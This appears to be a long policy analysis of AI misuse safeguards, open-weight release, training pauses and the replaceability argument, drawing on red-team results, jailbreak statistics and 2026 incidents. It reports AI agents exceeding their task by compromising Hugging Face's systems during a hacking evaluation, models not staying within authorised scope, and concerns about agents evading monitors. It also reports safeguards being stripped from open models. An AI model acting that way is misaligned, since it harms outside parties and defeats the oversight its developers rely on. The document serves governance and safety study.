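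| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert-chosen attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the zeros are consistent with AISI's finding that every system could be defeated. They deliberately made their test easy to pass, and two of the four models failed it. They point out that the defences these two models lack are publicly known and that other companies already use them. A person who fails with one assistant can also try a less protected one, which limits what any single company's safeguards achieve.

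The same model can be well protected on one subject and poorly protected on another. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports that the speaker needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse. AISI found that other kinds of harmful request usually take much less time, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found that ten of the experts' combinations worked as universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5, but the newer version was no better protected on the other four subjects.

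This unevenness appears to come from differences in how much work companies put into safeguards. AISI found very little relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks (capability explained about 10% of the variation). A company therefore can't expect a more capable model to be safer against misuse, or blame weak safeguards on the state of the technology.

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given capability gets cheaper every year, and somebody will eventually build one without protections. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when criminals get cheap access to a capability. Defenders can use that time, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, to fix weaknesses and prepare. Seven hours of expert effort is better evidence that safeguards can achieve this more modest aim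 than that they can stop every attack.

### When the layers stop working

All of these results depend on requests going through the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the classifiers, the logs or the account system, so money spent on classifiers is partly wasted if the company's security is poor. Some legitimate customers also have more access than ordinary users, such as being able to train a hosted model further on their own data. AISI warns that such access can create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

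The layers also depend on someone being able to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block in subjects with few harmless uses. People rarely have a good reason to ask how to spread a nerve agent, for example. But a professional security tester and a criminal may send identical hacking requests, which even a better classifier can't tell apart, so some companies restrict their models' hacking features to vetted users.

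A service can refuse few requests overall and still refuse a large share of those from a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose a service refuses 0.05% of all requests, half of those refusals fall on virologists, and virologists send one request in a thousand. The service then refuses a quarter of virologists' requests. Most customers would never notice, but the people best placed to use the model against disease might give up on it.

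### What publishing the weights removes

Publishing a model's weights removes the account checks, logs and suspensions, because requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer. The classifiers are separate programs, and Clifford notes that people can often disable such filters by changing a few lines of code. Refusal training remains in the weights, but AISI reports that basic techniques remove it cheaply. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies on other people's computers. The main remaining protection is data filtering, if the developer used it.

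AISI's experts defeated the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as they took with the less well-defended hosted models. Hosting a model with poor safeguards may therefore protect the public hardly more than publishing it, though the host can add better safeguards later.

Licences are a weak substitute. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recount in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. They also cite research showing that standard tests often miss it when well-meaning users accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

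Open release also has substantial benefits. Researchers can examine a published model, repeat each other's experiments and find problems its developer missed. Outside researchers were able to test how long the data filtering in Evo 2 would last only because its developers had published the weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, and a start-up can build on one without worrying that the provider will raise its prices or withdraw the service.

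The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, and that its contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America increased sharply. They also cite a European Commission study that estimated open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. But they acknowledge that little research measures the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. The estimates for open science and open-source software make large benefits plausible, but they don't show how much would be lost if developers withheld only their most dangerous models.

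### Releasing models by degrees

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the simple choice between open and closed release with degrees of openness that depend on how well a developer has demonstrated that release is safe. Government institutes such as AISI would work with specialists in fields like biosecurity to set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would test their models against specific threats before deciding how to release them.

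Most models would probably remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank share sensitive records only with approved users. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Developers would have to pay for the vetting, the monitoring and the computers.

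The restricted download is the weakest part of the plan. It reduces the number of people who have the weights, but each of them can remove the safeguards, and one careless or dishonest researcher can make the weights public. A sandbox avoids this because requests still go through the provider's computers, where the provider can filter and log them. It is more suitable for a biologist who wants to use the model than for a safety researcher who needs to retrain it.

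Showing that a model is safe is harder if the developer plans to publish its weights. A developer that hosts its model can point to classifiers, monitoring and the hours that testers spent failing to get past them, but this evidence does not support publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues call for more research on safeguards that resist removal but describe current methods as early-stage. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning" methods. For now, a developer would mostly have to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that the capability adds little to what people can already do. A developer that hopes to publish a model therefore has to think about this before training it.

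The proposal also needs companies to apply similar standards. In 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4's weights private and warned that the model might pose a high risk of helping with weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, with published weights, scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. Those tests do not measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so the comparison doesn't prove R1 was as dangerous. Without common tests, outsiders can't tell whether one company was too cautious or the other too careless.

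Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. If a company hosted such a model, people in other countries could still use it, but only on the company's terms.

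## Deciding not to train, continue or release

A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish can instead host it, keep it in-house, stop training it, or decide not to train it at all. Since 2023 the largest AI developers have published policies describing when they would take such steps. In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its policy to GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the policy's highest threshold. OpenAI delayed the model by a few weeks and then released it.

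### Thresholds for release and thresholds for development

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets one threshold for release and a higher one that also covers development. If a model reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability such as hacking, OpenAI promises to sufficiently minimise the risks before deploying it. The company can keep the model on its servers while engineers build its filters. If a model still in development reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also promises safeguards against the risks of development itself, whether or not it plans to release the model.

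Neither level is a ban. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a capability threshold, which combines a level of ability with the safeguards adequate for it, from a red line, which marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. By these definitions, Critical is a capability threshold, because OpenAI may keep training a model with Critical abilities as long as it judges the safeguards good enough. Even OpenAI's strictest rule about development is therefore mostly a requirement to put safeguards in place before training further.

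OpenAI's leaders make that judgement themselves. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which they can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements at other labs. Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a Google DeepMind model reached an "alert threshold", bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to approve a response plan, which could presumably be milder than a halt.

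Early policies from these three companies all set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if safeguards were insufficient, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now depends on what other companies have built as well as on the model and its safeguards, so a developer in a close race may never have to stop.

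In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after Astra neared the Critical level. The new rules could be stricter or looser, but a voluntary threshold is a weaker promise if the company can revise it just as a model is about to reach it.

### Harm that comes before release

Many safety policies concentrate on tests before a public launch. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that such tests come too late for some of the worst risks. Crash-testing a car before it is sold makes sense because the main danger is to its users, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it, while it is still inside the company. A thief might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model in secret, or the model might pursue goals that nobody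 intended. The first two are cases of misuse that filters on a public service cannot stop.

METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risk from its customers by withdrawing a model, and the risk from its staff by shutting down internal use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if all further training stops. The company could delete every copy, but that is a lot to ask after an expensive training run. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. It also wants them to secure the weights they already have before developing more powerful models.

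METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms and is probably necessary. But it doesn't estimate how likely theft or abuse by employees is, and the case against training a dangerous model depends heavily on that. A company with excellent security could train such a model with little risk of theft, and would then need another reason not to.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face while running a hacking evaluation. The agents went beyond their task during OpenAI's own testing, and no customer had told them to attack anyone, so this was not misuse by a user. The incident is direct evidence for METR's warning about a model's own actions, but not for its warnings about thieves and employees. It also shows that a developer's work can harm outsiders before a release.

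The incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI should not have built the model. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI could have avoided the harm by applying those safeguards to its internal testing, without giving up any capability.

### Five decisions in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back their most advanced models at least five times.

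| Decision | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | Two weeks, and longer for some large runs | The Hugging Face incident | The main large run restarted on 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work below new security standards, and parts of development and release | 27 days from the first public warning to release | Hacking ability | Release on 3 September, with the most advanced hacking features restricted |
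| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | More safety work |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of safety, with no specific incident | Anthropic may extend the delay |

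Astra is the only one of the five in which misuse by customers was clearly a main concern. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI then gathered unusually concrete evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

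It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to stop the requests it doesn't refuse, and attackers can keep trying. OpenAI added classifiers, monitored risky accounts across conversations, and initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It concluded that these measures sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but it was judging its own model against a standard it had written.

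OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Crossing the Critical threshold affected when OpenAI released Astra and who got full access, but it did not lead the company to leave out the hacking skills.

The August pause came from a different worry, that OpenAI's own models would act without authorisation during training. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also moved resources towards safety. The lasting computing overhead of the new monitoring, which Constantin puts at about 20%, may matter more than the lost two weeks.

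OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August under the new requirements, but had to stop again about three weeks later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment, and its engineers fixed the weaknesses the agents found. OpenAI also said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

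OpenAI restarted training on its own judgement, and outsiders could not fully confirm that its repairs had worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

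Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a decision about release, because OpenAI had already built the model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within scope. In one set of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the first Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of cases. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Holding the model back keeps customers from misusing it, but METR's worries about thieves and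 employees remain as long as OpenAI keeps the weights.

Anthropic's delay comes closest to an upstream development decision, because the company acted before pretraining began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

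Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a few weeks before his announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. At that speed, a company that lost six full weeks of a year would still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic is also postponing only pretraining, so other work can continue. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race as well.

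No company in these cases has announced that it would permanently give up a dangerous capability. These cases may be unrepresentative, since a company that quietly decides not to train a model has little reason to tell anyone. But most of what companies have disclosed in 2026 concerns delays, and most of it concerns models acting on their own.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He mentions careful training and a willingness to hold a model back when discussing the danger of losing control of it. A developer who thinks this way will see misuse mainly as a reason for better safeguards, and rarely as a reason not to build.

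### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more regular way of making these decisions. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, the phase in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, counting design, training and fine-tuning as development.

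When nobody is sure whether training is safe, such a requirement would make the company wait for an approved safety case, instead of letting it carry on until someone shows that the training is dangerous.

OpenAI had put part of this into practice by November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives each research job an identity number and checks whether the job still has permission to run whenever it needs output from a model. If a monitor decides to stop a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. Researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. OpenAI also wrote in November that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

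This is a stronger commitment than a promise to pause when things look bad, but it has limits as a protection against misuse. OpenAI's proposal concerns reinforcement learning, which starts from a model that has already learned a great deal in pretraining. A safety case at that point can stop a company from strengthening a model's hacking skills, but it comes too late to decide whether the model should learn dangerous biology in pretraining. The published guidelines also emphasize misalignment. A developer might make a convincing case that a model will follow instructions and stay in its test environment, but that model could still be very useful to a criminal who instructs it.

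A requirement for safety cases may produce more paperwork without stopping many training runs if the standard of proof is low. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

### What experts favoured in 2024

Two surveys from 2024, well before Astra, asked experts about measures like these. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures across four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The ranges below run from the kind of risk with the least agreement to the one with the most.

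| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Filtering prompts and answers | 51–84% |
| Outside limits that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment | 51–78% |

Experts supported halts and filters nearly equally. All five measures were among the eight that Uuk and colleagues prioritized, based on agreement and on how often experts included them in their preferred combinations. Assessing a model's risks before training it and carefully selecting training data were also among the 27 measures, but neither made the eight. The experts apparently had more confidence in examining a finished model than in forecasting the abilities of a planned one.

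The survey recorded experts' opinions, not how much harm each measure prevents. It also asked them to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, so it doesn't show that they would trust a company to halt voluntarily. Only about six respondents (7.9%) came from industry. Several of the risks in the survey, such as bias, have little to do with misuse.

Schuett and colleagues asked more directly about thresholds. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and judged up to 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as deciding when a model needs more scrutiny, when development should pause, and when the developer may deploy. They did not want companies or governments to set the thresholds alone. Many worried that conflicts of interest might lead a company to underestimate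 a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold.

Most of the experts thought that a company whose model crosses a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. They were also divided about thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. Outsiders can check that amount fairly easily, but companies can find ways around such thresholds, and computing use is an imperfect guide to danger. Some participants doubted that thresholds of any kind were a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking about thresholds may itself have suggested that they are desirable. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the experts' preference for disclosure, but the experts gave no clear answer on whether it should have stopped there.

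### Competition and the law

The main objection to relying on company decisions is that competition will weaken them. Anthropic's change of policy in February supports this objection, because a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead is weakest when competitors are close. OpenAI has complained about the same pressure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

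The difficulty of this problem depends on how much a company gains by continuing to train while its rival pauses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause is worth 3 units to each of two companies in harm avoided. A company loses 1 unit by pausing if its rival also pauses, and 5 if it pauses alone. Each company is therefore 2 units better off if both pause, but a company that pauses alone is 2 units worse off. If a company that keeps training while its rival pauses ends up only 1 unit better off, both will want to pause as long as each is confident that the other will, so reliable information may be enough. But if overtaking a paused rival leaves a company 4 units better off, each does better by continuing even when it fully trusts the other. An agreement will then hold only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2 units.

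Outside evaluators can help provide the information needed for these decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR, access to unreleased models, source code and training data. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. One of the evaluators, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

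If the temptation to overtake is strong, companies also need penalties, and the usual reply is that the law can supply them. Amodei now argues for this himself. Diario TI reports that he thinks self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train or internally use a new frontier model, and regulators to have the power to block training, internal use or release. He also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build its successors. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could abandon them next year, which is a good argument for his proposal.

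OpenAI's documents suggest that current law covers only part of AI development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) explained when it introduced that document in May that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI's promise about Critical models in development therefore seems to rest largely on its own policy.

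California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful before release, but lawsuits are slow and usually come after the harm. Legislators can act earlier by banning a category of system, as the EU has done with certain image generators.

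A general law about dangerous capabilities would need a way to measure them. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on shared capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds one. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Nor can a regulator tell from a model's general skill at predicting text whether it can help make a pathogen. The regulator would still need tests for each dangerous skill, like those OpenAI ran on Astra, and someone other than the developer would have to run them.

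OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. Even a law with good tests and heavy penalties would bind only the developers it covers, and others could still build the same capability.

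## Whether abstaining helps if others build the same thing

A company that gives up a dangerous capability may see a competitor offer the same thing a few months later, perhaps as a free download. Many people conclude that giving it up is pointless. Their argument, often called the replaceability objection, has two premises: others will soon have the capability, and attackers who cannot use one company's model will use another's. If both are true, the company loses customers without preventing any misuse.

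The objection is about consequences, and some people would refuse regardless of them. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job working on them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought George could still have good reason to decline, because it matters to him what he does as well as what happens. An engineer might feel the same about building a hacking model, but this reason for refusing gives no grounds for expecting fewer attacks.

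Both premises are also matters of degree. "Soon" might mean two months or two years, and some attackers will switch while others give up. Abstaining prevents more misuse if others take longer to build the same thing and if more attackers give up.

### How far behind the others are

Among competing models, open-weight ones matter most for misuse because nobody can monitor the people who download them. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. The average was three months in its earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025. For the 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better.

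The "not clearly better" test is lenient toward open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

Open-weight models may lag closed ones by a different amount in hacking than in general ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI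 had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on these tests.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI's researchers did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, as a motivated attacker would, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

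Newer models have not settled the question. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, well behind the leading US models at attacking software, though ahead of GLM-5.2. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model.

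Current evidence therefore suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly two to seven months, with the lag in hacking towards the upper end. AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. AISI's results also do not cover other kinds of misuse.

The lag closes partly because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Models of a given ability also get easier to run. According to an August 2025 finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models that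 fit on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models from a year or less earlier.

The premise that others will soon have the capability is therefore well supported for hacking and general ability, but it depends on what a few companies choose to publish. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag on this measure would almost double immediately.

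### Whether blocked attackers switch

When people who are blocked from using one tool, target or method switch to another, criminologists call it displacement. Nobody seems to have measured it well among people blocked by an AI company, but researchers have studied it where governments or suppliers made other dangerous things harder to get.

Until the 1960s, the gas in British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and people used it in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then moved to less toxic gas. According to *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988), suicides by household gas fell from 2,368 a year to 23 between 1963 and 1975, and all suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by 324. If that whole increase came from people who would otherwise have used gas, about one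 in seven switched methods. The comparison had no control group, but suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, so a general decline is unlikely to explain the fall.

Sri Lanka restricted the most toxic pesticides in 1995 and another dangerous one in 1998. *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues, 2007) examined three decades of national trends. The suicide rate peaked at 47 per 100,000 people in 1995 and had halved by 2005, and there were 19,769 fewer suicides in the ten years after 1995 than in the ten years before. Unemployment, alcohol misuse and the civil war did not follow the same pattern. *Suicide Prevention through Means Restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) studied further bans between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other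 methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1.

Many people in Sri Lanka still took pesticides, but the ones available were less likely to kill them. So displacement can save lives when the substitute is less lethal. An attacker who has to use a weaker model may likewise try just as often but succeed less often.

The American market for methamphetamine recovered much faster. In mid-1995, federal agents shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make the drug. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdowns. The price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions approached their old levels within 18 months. If admissions recovered at a steady rate, the operation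 prevented about four and a half months' worth of them (an average reduction of 25% over 18 months).

These cases probably differ because of who had to adapt. A suicidal crisis often passes, and a person in one may not look for a second method. Drug makers had customers waiting and a strong incentive to find new suppliers. Someone who misuses an AI model on impulse may give up when it refuses, but a ransomware gang is a business like the drug makers, and a terrorist group may spend years on a single plan. A determined attacker who expects an unprotected model within months can also wait for it, so blocking him now may only postpone the attack.

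Anyone with the skills to run a downloaded model also loses little by switching to one. A Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, describes tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI, on two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model 27, so an attacker who switched would still lose some capability.

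### What abstaining prevents in an invented example

Suppose a new capability would lead to 10 attacks a month for 24 months, or 240 in all, and other developers publish equivalents without safeguards after month 4. A company can either build the capability with safeguards that stop 90% of attacks or not build it.

If all blocked attackers switch as soon as they can, either measure works for only four months. Safeguards avert 9 × 4 = 36 attacks, and not building averts 10 × 4 = 40. If only half of the blocked attackers switch, safeguards avert another 4.5 × 20 = 90 attacks over the remaining 20 months, and not building averts another 5 × 20 = 100.

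| Situation | Averted by safeguards | Averted by not building |
|---|---|---|
| Every blocked attacker switches | 36 | 40 |
| Half of them switch | 126 | 140 |
| Every one switches, but not building delays the equivalents to month 12 | 36 | 120 |
| No equivalent appears in the 24 months | 216 | 240 |

Replaceability therefore removes most of the benefit of not building, and the same share of the benefit of safeguards, because an attacker may need only one unprotected model, however many protected ones there are. This makes "somebody else will build it" a poor argument for building the capability with good safeguards. Anyone who fully accepts both premises should expect little from either measure after month 4.

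These figures are too high if blocked attackers are willing to wait. If everyone blocked in the first four months waits until month 5 and then attacks, the first row falls to zero for both measures.

People who raise this objection tend to leave out that legitimate users can switch to the equivalents too. Replaceability counts against abstaining when attackers switch more readily than legitimate users do. In the earlier comparison with a filter, not building was the better choice once V, the ratio of the harm of all misuse to the value of all legitimate use, exceeded 9.95. If both groups switch equally readily, not building prevents only four months of misuse but also loses society only four months of legitimate use, so the threshold stays at 9.95. If half of the legitimate users never switch, perhaps because a hospital does not trust an unfamiliar model, the loss is equivalent to 14 months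 of legitimate use and the threshold rises to about 35.

A company that abstains loses the revenue whether or not a competitor builds the same thing, which helps explain why the objection is popular among developers. But the public doesn't lose anything when a competitor makes the sale instead.

### Whether building speeds up the others

The third row of the table matters most to the argument. When every attacker switches, improving the safeguards from 90% to 100% would avert only four more attacks, while each month the company delays others' equivalents would avert ten. A company deciding whether to abstain should therefore ask mainly whether building the capability would help others build it sooner.

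A company that builds a system could make it easier for others to build the same thing. Competitors can learn from a public success that an approach works, which can save them from spending money on approaches that don't. They can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The model's weights can also leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

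The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. If so, Kimi K3 may have gained general ability from the answers of leading models but less hacking skill, because those models are trained to withhold it. Safeguards would then slow imitation as well as misuse. This is speculative, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking ability.

The history of Claude Mythos Preview is more discouraging for anyone hoping to delay others. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders. By September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques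 got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. (They wrote this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and whose own protected models resisted the same techniques in its tests.)

So restricting access did not keep the capability rare for long. But Anthropic built the model and announced what it could do, so the episode can't show when GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had done neither. The best available clue to how much abstaining would delay similar models is the company's lead over its competitors. If three competitors are about to finish similar models, one company's abstention will barely delay the capability. A company far ahead could delay it by months, because the others would have to work out how to build such a model themselves.

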